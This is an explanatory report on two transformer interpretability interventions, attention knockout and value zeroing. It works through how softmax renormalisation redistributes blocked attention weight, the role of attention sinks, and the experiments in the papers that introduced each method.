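# Attention Knockout and Value Zeroing: What Happens to the Blocked Attention Weight

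## How an attention head moves information, and two ways to cut a connection

Attention knockout and value zeroing are two experiments on transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. Researchers use them to test whether one word in a text passes information to another inside the network, by cutting the connection between the two words and checking whether the output changes. The experiments make the cut at different points in the same calculation. Knockout prevents one word from drawing on another, and a normalising step then redistributes the blocked word's share of attention among the remaining words. Value zeroing leaves all the shares unchanged but sets the blocked word's contribution to zero. The two experiments can therefore produce different results for the same connection.

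### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "Pietro Mennea" can be split into four tokens: "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that can have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers (48 in the largest GPT-2, an early OpenAI model) and uses the resulting vector at the last position to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Given "Beats Music is owned by", a model that has learned this fact assigns a high probability to "Apple".

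Each position carries one running vector from the bottom of the stack to the top. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel between layers. A layer does not overwrite this vector. It adds to it, once from an attention block and once from a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron):

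vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

At any depth, then, the residual stream is the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. (The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most accounts drop for simplicity.)

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes attention as routing and combining information across positions, and the MLP as transforming what is already at a position. The same MLP runs separately at every position. When it runs at "by", its only input is the vector at "by", so information from "Beats" can reach it only if attention has already moved that information to "by".

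Attention is the only part of the network that connects positions, so any critical information moving between them has to pass through it. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) start from this point in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, which introduced attention knockout under that name. Elhage and colleagues show that a model with no attention can predict the next token only from the present one, so it can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack" and very little else.

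The argument shows that *some* attention connection carried the information, but not necessarily the direct one. "Music" can pick up information from "Beats" in an early layer, and "by" can pick it up from "Music" in a later one. Cutting the connection from "by" to "Beats" blocks the direct route in the layers where the researcher makes the cut, but leaves this indirect route open.

### Inside one head

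An attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel, each adding its own output to the residual stream. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design. Each head multiplies the residual stream at every position by three learned matrices to produce three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. The head compares the query at one position with the keys at all the positions it may draw on, and the better a key matches, the more of that position's value goes into the output. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, compares this to a memory with addresses and contents, where the head matches the query against the addresses and returns an average of the contents stored there.

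In detail, for a single query q, there are three steps. First the head computes an attention score for each key:

score of key j = (q · k_j) / √d

Here d is the number of entries in the query and key vectors. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and dividing by √d keeps them in a range where the next step behaves well. That step is the softmax, which turns the scores into attention weights:

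weight of key j = exp(score j) / (exp(score 1) + exp(score 2) + … + exp(score n))

Finally the head adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight:

output = weight 1 · v₁ + weight 2 · v₂ + … + weight n · v_n

One more learned matrix converts this sum into the form that the head adds to the residual stream at the query's position.

Softmax computes each weight by dividing one term of a sum by the whole sum, so the weights for a given query always add up to one, whatever the scores are. Lowering one weight therefore raises the others, even though nothing about the other keys has changed. Researchers call the set of weights for one query a row, because they usually write the weights as a table with one row per query.

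Suppose a head has only three keys, with scores of 1.61, 1.10 and 0.69. Their exponentials are about 5, 3 and 2, which sum to 10, so the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The output is 0.5v₁ + 0.3v₂ + 0.2v₃.

Papers use these terms inconsistently. In this report, "attention score" always means the number before the softmax, which many authors call a logit, and "attention weight" means the share after it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), uses "attention score matrix" for the output of the softmax, as do many other papers. A paper's formula is therefore a more reliable way to tell which cut it made than its terminology.

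Queries and keys together determine how much weight each token gets, which is the head's routing. The values are its content. Elhage and colleagues stress that which tokens a head moves information from is separate from what it reads there and how it writes the result. They add that the weight on one token also depends on the scores of all the others, because the softmax normalises over the whole row. This matters for knockout because a researcher can change a single value vector without affecting the routing, but changing one token's score also changes the other weights in the row.

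### Changing one thing and running the network again

The attention weights alone don't show which connections matter. A large weight on a tiny value vector delivers almost nothing, and later layers can cancel or leave unused what a head has delivered. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), which introduced value zeroing, tests this on the language model BERT, using sentences in which one visible word determines the form of a hidden one. In "Jeffrey has not passed these museums", for example, "museums" determines whether the hidden word is "this" or "these". Raw attention weights were worse than random numbers at identifying the deciding word.

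So researchers intervene. An intervention forces one internal quantity of the network to a new value, lets the rest of the computation run on from there, and compares the output with that of an untouched run. Zhang and colleagues write the effect as a difference:

effect = F(run with the change) − F(untouched run)

F is any single number that describes the output, such as the probability of the correct next token. If the effect is large, the quantity mattered for that behaviour on that input. Each intervention requires a new run of the network, so testing every connection takes more compute as the number of connections grows.

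*PatchLens* (2026), a project that adapts these techniques for non-experts, gives an example. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter reruns the Colosseum prompt but replaces the vector at one layer and one position with one the model computed for the Eiffel Tower prompt. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that vector was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. If the answer stays at "Rome", the relevant information was somewhere else.

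This kind of substitution is called patching. Setting the quantity to zero or to an average is called ablation. The two cuts described next are both ablations, but they change different quantities.

### The two cuts

Attention knockout blocks the connection between a query and a chosen token position, the target key, by setting that key's attention score for the query to minus infinity before the softmax. Transformers that write from left to right already use this kind of mask. Vaswani and colleagues set the scores of later positions to minus infinity so that the model could not draw on later tokens, and knockout adds one more entry to the same mask. In the three-key head, knocking out the first key replaces its exponential, 5, with 0. The other exponentials are still 3 and 2, but they now sum to 5 instead of 10, so the remaining weights double to 0.6 and 0.4, and the output is 0.6v₂ + 0.4v₃.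 *WISH* (2026), a method for explaining models that combine images and text, derives the general rule that the softmax redistributes the removed weight in proportion to the weights the remaining keys already had.

In value zeroing, the head computes its scores and weights as usual, but the experimenter replaces the target key's value vector with zeros when the head adds up the output for the query. The three weights stay at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but the first key contributes nothing, so the output is 0.3v₂ + 0.2v₃. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* uses this design because deleting the token from the layer's input would also alter its query and key, and therefore the attention weights. A comparison with the untouched run would then mix two changes. A related method, value replacement, also keeps the weights but substitutes another vector for the value, such as an average value or the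 value from a different input.

Value zeroing keeps the attention weights unchanged in the layer where the experimenter makes the cut, but weights in later layers can shift after either value zeroing or knockout. Both cuts alter the residual stream at the query's position, and later layers compute their queries, keys and values from the altered vector.

Three letters are enough to describe both cuts. Write *p* for the target key's attention weight in the untouched run and *v* for its value vector. Write *m* for the remaining average, the weighted average of the other keys' values once their weights have been scaled up to sum to one. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026), a study of attention in a robot-control model, uses the same quantity: add up the other values with their original weights, then divide by 1 − *p*. In the three-key head *p* is 0.5, *v* is v₁, and *m* is (0.3v₂ + 0.2v₃)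 / 0.5, or 0.6v₂ + 0.4v₃. The untouched output of any head is then

output = *p*·*v* + (1 − *p*)·*m*

Knockout turns this into *m*, and value zeroing turns it into (1 − *p*)·*m*. The two results differ by *p*·*m*, which is the weight the softmax removes from the target key multiplied by the average of the remaining values.

### Attention sinks

One kind of token makes the freed weight very large. Because a row has to sum to one, a head must place its full budget even when no key is a good match for the query. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, gave this explanation for a pattern they saw in several language models, where the first few tokens drew a great deal of attention whatever they happened to be. An attention sink is a token that draws a large share of attention from many queries regardless of its content. It is often the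 first token, which every later position can see. In a typical prompt to Llama 405B, a large model from Meta, almost 80% of the attention goes there, according to Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*

Many sinks have an unusually small value vector. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports this for the first token of LLaMA3-8B. A head that puts most of its weight on such a token adds very little to the residual stream, so it is effectively switched off for that query. A sink does not need a small value vector, however. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) describes sinks in image models that have values of ordinary size and send a shared signal to many positions.

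For a sink with *p* = 0.8 and a value near zero, the two cuts have very different effects. Value zeroing barely changes the head's output, because the sink contributed almost nothing. Knockout multiplies every other weight in the row by five, so a head that had added little to the residual stream for that query now adds a full-strength average of the remaining tokens' values.

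## Running an attention knockout and tracking where the weight goes

An attention knockout compares two runs of a model on the same text:

1. Run the model normally. Save the probability of the correct answer, and save the attention weights too.
2. Choose the query positions that will lose access, the target keys they will lose access to, and the heads and layers in which the cut applies.
3. Add minus infinity to the attention score of every chosen query-key pair, before the softmax.
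4. Run the model again on the same text and compare the two probabilities.

### Choosing what to block

To find out where a model picks up a fact, researchers usually cut connections from the last position, because the model computes its next token there, but the result can depend on this choice. In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images, five irrelevant images alongside the relevant one. They collected the questions that the model answered correctly without the extra images and incorrectly with them. They then blocked attention to the irrelevant images in nine of the model's 28 layers. Blocking it from the last position alone fixed 3% of the failures, while blocking it from all the text after the images fixed 47%. Most of the interference evidently reached the last position through the words of the question,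 so cutting only the direct connections from the last position to the images didn't stop it.

The effect also depends on which heads are blocked. Geva and colleagues block every head in a layer. *WISH* blocks only the heads that rank highest on a quick estimate of how much each knockout affects a given word. In one example, it selects 71 of a model's 1,024 heads. Blocking attention from the last position to the image in such heads lowered the log-probability of an object's name in a photo caption by 0.53 to 1.75, depending on the model. This divides the probability by 1.7 to 5.8. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen heads changed the log-probability by at most 0.04.

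A knockout takes little code, because the researcher only adds entries to the mask that already hides later tokens. Instead of minus infinity, many programs add a large negative number such as −10,000 to the blocked score, because the exponential of the result rounds to zero. Adding −5 would not be enough, since it leaves 0.7% of the original exponential.

Geva and colleagues report the outcome as the relative change in the correct answer's probability, so a drop from 0.50 to 0.20 is a change of −60%.

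### Every remaining weight grows by the same factor

The size of the redistribution follows from the softmax formula. Let Z be the sum of the exponentials of all the scores in a row. The target key's weight *p* is its own exponential divided by Z, so its exponential equals *p*·Z. A knockout replaces that term with zero, and the sum shrinks from Z to (1 − *p*)·Z. Every other key keeps its exponential and divides it by the smaller sum:

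new weight of key j = exp(score j) / ((1 − *p*)·Z) = old weight of key j / (1 − *p*)

So the knockout multiplies every remaining weight by 1/(1 − *p*). This factor is about 1.05 when *p* is 0.05, 2 when *p* is 0.5 and 100 when *p* is 0.99. The same formula holds for several blocked keys if *p* is their combined weight, and *WISH* derives it in this form. The ratios between the remaining weights don't change. *Beyond the Sink Token* (2026), a study of attention in models that combine images and text, notes the same property for edits to a sink's score.

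Each head has its own *p* for each query, so a knockout across a whole layer scales the weights by a different factor in every head. The formula predicts the new weights exactly only in the first layer with a cut. That cut changes the residual stream, so later layers compute different scores even before the mask applies. To find where the weight went in those layers, a researcher has to save the attention rows from both runs and compare them.

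Papers do not always mention the redistribution. Huynh and colleagues write that after their knockout "all other attention connections remain unchanged". This is true of the other scores in the first masked layer, but not of the weights. Their measurements allow a rough estimate of the effect. The question tokens gave roughly 10 to 15% of their attention to images, and with five irrelevant images present, the relevant one received 23 to 39% of that. The irrelevant images therefore held about 6 to 12% of an average row. Blocking them multiplies every other weight in such a row, including the weight on the relevant image, by about 1.07 to 1.13. This change is modest, but it could be much larger in a head that concentrates on the irrelevant images. The extra weight on useful tokens may have helped repair some of the answers, but the experiment does not show how many.

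### Zeroing the weight after the softmax

A researcher can also get the same result as a knockout by setting the target key's weight to zero after the softmax and dividing the other weights by their sum. That sum is 1 − *p*, so each remaining weight again becomes its old value divided by 1 − *p*.

Without the division, the row sums to 1 − *p* instead of one, and the head's output is (1 − *p*)·*m*, the same as with value zeroing. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard et al., 2025) describes attention knockout as zeroing the attention weights. That description fits both procedures, so readers need the formula or the code to tell which one was used.

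Researchers were zeroing attention weights and renormalising the rest before the name "attention knockout" was in use. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used the procedure on non-transformer text classifiers to test whether the items with the most attention determined a classifier's decision. In the main version, a recurrent network produced a vector for each sentence, a final attention layer averaged those vectors into one vector for the document, and a linear layer chose the class. Serrano and Smith erased the sentence with the highest weight, renormalised the remaining weights and checked whether the predicted class changed. They did the same with a randomly chosen sentence.

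On four datasets of questions and reviews, erasing the top sentence changed the decision for only about 9 to 14% of documents. Serrano and Smith found this surprising, because these models usually spread their attention over ten sentences or fewer. They suggest that several sentences often carry the same signal, as when more than one sentence of a question shows that the topic is sport. Renormalising helps the remaining sentences compensate for the erased one, because their weights again sum to 1. The attention layer outputs their weighted average, *m*, and if they also point to sport, the classifier receives nearly the same vector as before.

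The original reason for renormalising still applies. Without renormalisation, the document vector would shrink towards zero in a way that did not occur in the classifier's training, so the classifier's response might not represent its normal behaviour. This favours knockout over any cut that leaves a row of attention weights summing to less than 1. The argument is weaker when *p* is large, because multiplying small leftover weights by 5 or 100 can also produce a vector unlike any in training.

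### Partial suppression, and rows with nothing left

A researcher can weaken a connection instead of cutting it, by multiplying the target key's exponential by a number η between 0 and 1. Since η·exp(score) equals exp(score + log η), this is the same as adding log η to the score. *AdaEraser* (2026), a method for removing objects from pictures, uses this equivalence. At η = 1 nothing changes, and as η approaches 0, log η approaches minus infinity and the cut becomes a full knockout. In between:

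new target weight = η·*p* / (1 − *p* + η·*p*)

Every other weight is its old value divided by the same denominator. Because of that denominator, halving the exponential does not halve the weight. For *p* = 0.8, setting η = 0.5 only lowers the weight to 0.67, and lowering it to 0.4 takes η = 1/6.

*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) applies a multiplier of this kind to the parts of a prompt where the user pushes the model towards an answer. A multiplier of zero masks those tokens completely, and the method then requires some attention weight to be on other tokens.

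Every knockout must leave at least one key unblocked in each row. If a researcher blocks them all by setting their scores to negative infinity, the sum of the exponentials is zero and each weight becomes zero divided by zero. Software usually returns "not a number", and the error spreads to everything computed from that row. If the researcher instead adds a large negative number, such as −10,000, to every score, the original weights can remain, because adding the same constant to every score in a row does not affect the softmax. If rounding wipes out the small differences between the scores, every key gets equal weight. In either case the run finishes normally and looks like a valid knockout.

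This mistake is easy to make at the first token of a left-to-right model. That token can attend only to itself, so blocking that connection empties its row. *WISH* avoids the problem by blocking only image tokens, which leaves the text tokens in every row. Serrano and Smith ran into it in a test where they erased items one at a time until the decision changed. When they had to erase the last item too, they replaced the attention layer's output with a vector of zeros.

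### An existing sink takes most of the freed weight

All remaining weights grow by the same factor, so the largest one gains the most. A key that held 84% of the remaining weight receives 84% of the freed weight.

In an example row, an attention sink holds 0.80 of the weight, the target key 0.05 and all other tokens together 0.15. The table lists the weights after knocking out the target and, for comparison, after knocking out the sink.

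| Token | Untouched | Target blocked | Sink blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.80 | 0.842 | 0 |
| Target | 0.05 | 0 | 0.25 |
| All others | 0.15 | 0.158 | 0.75 |

Blocking the target frees 0.05 of attention weight, of which 0.042 goes to the sink and 0.008 to the other tokens combined. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, its extra weight adds almost nothing to the head's output. The sink acts as a buffer here, and the main effect of the knockout is the loss of the target's content, which is what the researcher wanted to measure. Blocking the sink removes this buffer, as the last column shows.

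In *VisiPruner*, Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured where freed weight went in a model that combines images and text. Such models can have visual sinks, which are image tokens that draw attention whatever the question is, as well as text sinks near the start of the prompt. In one example, they removed visual sinks that held about 0.053 of the attention weight, and the text sinks gained about 0.051, or roughly 95% of the freed weight. The proportional rule gives the same result if the text sinks already held about 0.90 of the row. However, this is a single example, and they deleted the tokens instead of masking connections to them, which could have shifted other scores as well.

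Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, used a different intervention on four models and found that the attention also moved to the text sink. They edited the keys of the visual sinks so that these sinks stopped attracting attention, and left the value vectors unchanged. The text sink's share of the question's attention rose by 0.10 to 0.21. Attention to the object the question was about stayed the same, and accuracy changed by at most three points. Removing a distracting token therefore can't be expected to increase attention to the relevant one.

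Where the weight goes can matter more than what the blocked tokens contain. Fan and colleagues showed this with LLaVA-v1.5 7B, another model for images and text, on GQA, a set of questions about pictures. When they stopped text tokens from attending to any image token in the first two layers, accuracy fell from 61.95 to 57.41. When they instead moved all of the text tokens' attention to the image onto one arbitrarily chosen image token, accuracy was 61.98. The model could do without nearly all of the image's content in those layers, provided that the weight did not move to the text, so the drop in the first test does not show that the model uses that content there.

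The result was different in layers 9 to 15. Blocking the image lowered accuracy to 51.73, and moving the weight onto a single image token lowered it further, to 49.42. Keeping the weight on the image did not help, so the loss of content better explains the drop.

Some researchers design knockouts around attention sinks. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) knocks out attention to every token except the first and the current one, so the freed weight can go only to those two. This is meant to keep the model working in a reasonably normal range.

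### The experiment that gave the method its name

Geva and colleagues introduced attention knockout to find where a model retrieves a fact, such as who owns Beats Music. They used the 48-layer GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J. From CounterFact, a collection of factual statements, they sampled 1,209 queries that GPT-2 already completed correctly and 1,199 that GPT-J did. They then blocked the last position from attending either to the subject ("Beats Music") or to the other tokens ("is owned by"), in all heads of several neighbouring layers at once.

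Blocking attention to the subject tokens in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens lowered it by 35 to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. Geva and colleagues conclude that the last position first collects the relation ("is owned by") and later uses it to extract the answer from the subject.

They also checked whether the attention output at the last position already pointed to the answer. They converted that output into a ranking of words and counted the queries for which the model's final answer ranked first in at least one layer of GPT-2. It did for 68.2% of queries with nothing blocked, for 30.2% when they blocked attention to the subject, and for none when the last position could attend only to the first token.

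When the last position could attend only to the subject tokens and itself, the rate was 42.1%. When Geva and colleagues also blocked every subject token except the last one, it rose slightly, to 44.4%. That rise is odd if a knockout only removes information. Redistribution could explain it, because blocking the other subject tokens gives more weight to the last one, where the model gathers most of its information about the subject. However, the difference is small, and they did not test this explanation.

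### Why researchers block a window of layers

Each layer has its own attention, so blocking attention between two positions in one layer leaves them connected in all the others. Geva and colleagues therefore blocked attention in a window of layers around each layer they tested, using nine layers for GPT-2 and five for GPT-J.

Blocking attention in a window of layers leaves the layers below it untouched, so content may have passed between the two positions before the first blocked layer. Geva and colleagues call this information leakage, which windows reduce but do not eliminate. They add that a connection is still critical if removing it harms the prediction, whatever leaked earlier. Leakage therefore matters most for null results. If the probability does not fall, the information may have arrived earlier or through a third token, so the experiment has not shown that the model ignores the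 target.

Wider windows block more of these routes, but they locate the transfer less precisely and do more general damage. Endy and colleagues used a nine-layer window for all their models. That window covered 37.5% of the layers in the smallest models, and the knockouts hurt those models much more than the larger ones. They found that smaller windows work better for small models. A wide window also repeats the redistribution in each of its layers, so any disturbance from the freed weight can build up.

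Freed attention weight may also have contributed to the original subject result. The subject comes first in "Beats Music is owned by", so unless a start marker precedes it, blocking the subject also blocks the first token, and the knockout would remove an attention sink along with the fact. Endy and colleagues confirm that GPT-2 depends heavily on the first position.

Endy and colleagues' experiments with Mamba make it unlikely that freed attention weight accounts for the whole effect. Mamba is a family of language models that carry information forward in a running state instead of using softmax attention. Endy and colleagues write that computation as a table of connections between tokens and set single entries to zero. No softmax follows, so no weight is freed. They tested 672 facts that all the models they compared completed correctly, and blocking the subject in the later-middle layers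 caused a clear drop in every model. The dependence on the first position, however, appeared in GPT-2 and not in the Mamba models. The comparison is indirect because Mamba differs from GPT-2 in other ways, but it suggests that losing the subject's content does damage by itself.

In their discussion of related work, Geva and colleagues write that value zeroing, which another group had developed at about the same time, "effectively results in the same blocking effect" as knockout. This is correct for the target's own content, but only knockout also scales up the contributions of the other tokens. Geva and colleagues did not treat the freed weight as a separate effect.

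## Zeroing or replacing value vectors while the weights stay fixed

A value edit begins with the same choices as a knockout: a target key, the query positions that will lose its content, and the heads and layers in which the edit applies. The researcher then swaps the target's value vector *v* for a replacement *r*, which in value zeroing is a vector of zeros, and the head's output becomes

output = *p*·*r* + (1 − *p*)·*m*

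This differs from the untouched output by *p*·(*r* − *v*), and the other tokens contribute exactly what they did before.

The researcher can measure the effect at the end of the edited layer by comparing the vector at the query position with the same vector from an unedited run. This comparison doesn't require a correct answer, but it can't show whether the model later uses what changed. The researcher can instead run the whole model and record the change in the answer's probability, as with a knockout.

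### One query or every query

A head computes one value vector per token, and every query that attends to the token uses that same vector. Overwriting the vector changes the content for all of those queries, including the token's own.

Within a single layer, the output vector at "by" is the same whether the researcher edits the value of "Beats" for "by" alone or for all queries, because positions don't receive each other's new outputs until the next layer. The same holds for every other query, so one run of the layer gives the effect on all of them.

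The two edits can give different results once the model runs to the end. Overwriting the vector also changes what "Music" receives from "Beats" in that layer, and "by" may pick up that change by attending to "Music" in a later layer. This broader edit tests whether the content of "Beats" matters to any position that attends to it in that layer, while the narrow edit tests a single connection. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) draws the same distinction for whole heads, noting that suppressing a head at every position also blocks paths through earlier positions, which an edit at only the final position leaves open.

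To replace a value for only one query, the researcher can leave the stored vector alone and add *p*·(*r* − *v*) to the head's output at that query. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of models that combine images and text, defines its value patch for a head at a single comma or colon. The patch changes the values the head reads at that position and keeps the attention weights of the run under test.

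### Heads that share a value vector

Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads have their own queries but share keys and values. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) lists head counts for some vision-language models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 28 query heads per layer but only four sets of keys and values, so overwriting one value vector affects seven heads. In LLaMA3-LLaVA-NeXT-8B, it affects four.

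To edit one head in such a model, a researcher has to make the correction at that head's own output, after the heads separate again. *A Implies B* (2024), a study of logical reasoning in Mistral-7B, points out that a single-head edit can still miss an effect, because the other heads in the group may do a similar job and outweigh the patched one. The study therefore also patches each group of four heads together. If the group edit has a large effect and the single-head edits do not, the heads may be compensating for one another.

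### Zero weights and zero inputs

Zeroing an attention weight *p* after the softmax, without renormalising the rest, has the same effect on that query's output as zeroing the value vector *v*, because both remove the product *p*·*v*. Zeroing the value vector also affects every other query that attends to it and, under grouped-query attention, the other heads that share it. Zeroing the weight is therefore the easiest way to zero a value for one query in one head. Replacing the value with a nonzero vector *r* for that query and head requires adding *p*·(*r* − *v*) to the head's output.

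Zeroing the token's whole input vector, rather than only its value vector, also changes its attention weight. *From Attention Masks to Inert Zero-Vector Tokens* (2026) explains that if the model adds no bias terms, a zero input produces a zero key, which produces a score of 0. The exponential of 0 is 1, so the empty token still receives some attention. In the three-key head from the first section, zeroing the first token's input changes its exponential from 5 to 1. The exponentials then sum to 6, and the output is 0.5v₂ + 0.33v₃, which lies between the results of value zeroing and knockout.

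Bias terms can also make value zeroing incomplete. BERT computes each value by multiplying the token's vector by a matrix and adding a fixed bias, so the researcher has to zero the result after the addition. Otherwise the bias remains as the token's value.

### The experiments that introduced value zeroing

Hosein Mohebbi and three colleagues introduced the method in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*. To find how much position i draws on token j in a given layer, they set the value of j to zero in every head, recompute the layer's output at i, and take the cosine distance from the original output:

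score(i, j) = 1 − cos(edited output at i, original output at i)

A score of 0 means the vector still points in the same direction, and a larger score means it has turned further. The researchers measured this at the end of the layer, after the residual stream, the MLP and layer normalisation, so the score includes the effects of parts of the layer that attention weights leave out. The results followed the same pattern when the researchers used Euclidean distance or a rank correlation instead.

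Leaving the queries and keys intact keeps the attention weights fixed and also preserves the target token's identity within the layer. Other tokens still attend to it but receive nothing from it, and its own vector still passes along the residual stream.

The researchers took 4,276 items from BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. The items cover number agreement between a noun and a reflexive pronoun ("Many teenagers were helping themselves"), a determiner and a noun, and a subject and a verb. As in the earlier "museums" example, they hid the word that has to agree, and one visible word, the cue, determines its number. They used half of the items to fine-tune the models and half to test them. BERT chose the right form 96% of the time before fine-tuning and 99% after it, so it must have been getting the number from the cue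 somewhere in the network.

The comparison included random scores, raw attention weights and several refinements of those weights. One refinement, attention norm, multiplies each weight by the size of the transformed value vector. Another, ALTI, also accounts for the residual stream. Three other methods used gradients, which estimate how sensitive the output is to small changes in each token's vector.

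The researchers first measured how much of each method's total score fell on the cue. Among the methods that trace mixing between tokens, value zeroing assigned the largest share to the cue across all of BERT's layers. It also did best on two other masked language models, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. The gradient methods picked out the cue only in the early layers.

A method could pass this test by matching what linguists expect, even if the model works differently. The researchers therefore trained a classifier to predict whether the hidden word was singular or plural from its vector at each layer, and checked whether it did better in layers where the scores showed more use of the cue. They measured success by how far the classifier could compress the labels, where 1 is no better than guessing. In fine-tuned BERT, compression rose from 1.52 to 1.72 at layer 4 and from 2.03 to 2.45 at layer 9, and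 value zeroing showed greater use of the cue at both layers. For value zeroing, the rank correlation between compression and cue use was 0.65 before fine-tuning and 0.64 after, compared with 0.52 and 0.56 for attention norm and about 0.1 for raw attention. BERT has only 12 layers, so value zeroing's lead over attention norm is weak evidence, but its lead over raw attention is large.

Finally, the researchers tested whether the scores were faithful to the model's decisions. They replaced one input word at a time with an "unknown" token, recorded how far the probability of the correct answer fell, and compared these drops with the scores combined across layers. Value zeroing had the highest rank correlation, at 0.26 before fine-tuning and 0.31 after. ALTI reached 0.17 and 0.19, and the correlation for raw attention was slightly negative.

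Even the strongest of these correlations is modest. Some disagreement is expected because replacing an input word also changes the attention weights. The comparison supports value zeroing over reading importance from attention weights, but it did not include attention knockout, so it doesn't show how value zeroing compares with blocking the scores.

### Speech, pronouns and translation

The same four researchers then applied the method to speech recognition in *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023). They used French words such as "livre" and "livres", which sound alike but differ in spelling, so the model has to tell singular from plural using a cue word such as "le" or "les". A spoken word covers about 19 frames of encoded audio on average, so they zeroed the values of all frames in the cue word and averaged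 the change over the frames of the ambiguous word.

They tested five models on 1,000 recordings. In XLSR-53, which has only an audio encoder, the cue contributed most in the middle layers. In Whisper, which also has a decoder that writes the text, the ambiguous word drew mainly on the cue in the text already written. A cruder intervention led to the same conclusion. Silencing the cue in the audio hardly changed Whisper's confidence in the right spelling, but blanking it out in the text lowered that confidence sharply. In the encoder-only models, silencing the cue lowered confidence.

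A distance score reflects any change to a vector, whether or not the change affects the answer. Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi (2024), in *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?*, therefore paired value zeroing with value replacement. They had BERT and GPT-2 predict the final pronoun in Wikipedia biographies containing two to six cues, words that could reveal the person's gender. Value zeroing indicated that BERT built its vector for the pronoun mainly from the first cue, while GPT-2 relied mainly on the later ones.

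For the replacement test, they wrote a gender-swapped version of each text, in which "Ron Masak is an American actor" became "Amy Willinsky is an American actress". They saved the value vectors from this version, put them into the original run one token and one layer at a time, and measured how much the probability of the correct pronoun fell. The pattern was mostly the same, except in GPT-2 on texts with only two cues, where replacing the first cue mattered more. The cues in those texts were a first name and a surname, and a surname carries little information about gender.

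More recently, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) tested value zeroing on translation models in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*. They used value zeroing and seven other methods to map which source words mattered for which translated words. They then fed each kind of map into the attention of a smaller model as it learned to translate, reasoning that better maps should help it more. With maps from mBART, a large multilingual model, value zeroing helped most for all three language pairs. From French to English, the small model scored 63.0 with value zeroing on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, compared with 59.7 with raw attention weights and about 27 with no map.

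These gains are only indirect evidence that value zeroing finds what the large model relied on. Nourbakhsh and colleagues computed the maps using the reference translation and supplied them to the small model at test time, so a map could help by revealing part of that translation. Raw attention also came close to the top here, although it had done worse than random numbers on BLiMP. A method's rank evidently depends a good deal on the task and the measure used.

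### What to put in place of the value

Zero is the easiest replacement, but it isn't necessarily neutral. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls it an arbitrary value for the model, and *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that zeros are typically unlike anything that occurs in a network during training, unless training randomly switched layers off. If all the value vectors in a head share a large common component, zeroing one removes that component along with the token's own content, and later layers may depend on both.

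Attention sinks with tiny value vectors are an exception, since zero is close to what the model already produces there. In image models, Fesser and colleagues found that replacing such a sink's value vector with an ordinary one did far more damage than zeroing it.

Replacing the value *v* with a mean changes the head's output by *p* times the difference between the mean and *v*, so it keeps the common component and removes only what distinguishes this token from the average. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes the general rule that a mean deletes the information that varies across the chosen texts and preserves what is constant. The choice of texts therefore determines what the experiment tests. For example, a mean over biographies of men would still carry the information that the subject is male, so substituting it for the value of "actor" would test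 very little about gender.

Replacing a value vector with one from another input, called a donor value, can test one specific piece of content. The gender-swapped biographies allow this because the donor text differs from the original only in names and gendered words. The two texts have to line up token by token, so Amirzadeh and colleagues chose stand-in names that split into the same number of tokens as the originals. A donor value from a random text is easier to find, but it adds unrelated content as well as removing the original.

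Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information the model needed. Spoofing is the harm that the replacement itself does, either by making the model treat the input as a different one or by clashing with information from the rest of the network. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant vector that damages the model's predictions least. Zeros and a mean are also constants, and no constant carries information about the input, so any damage they do beyond that of the best constant cannot come from deletion.

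They tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should continue with "John". For the median component, the best constant caused only 11.1% as much damage as zeros, 17.7% as much as a random donor and 33.0% as much as the mean. On this measure, nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component came from the choice of zero as the replacement. A donor text that differed only in the names came much closer to the best constant, which caused 88.9% as much damage.

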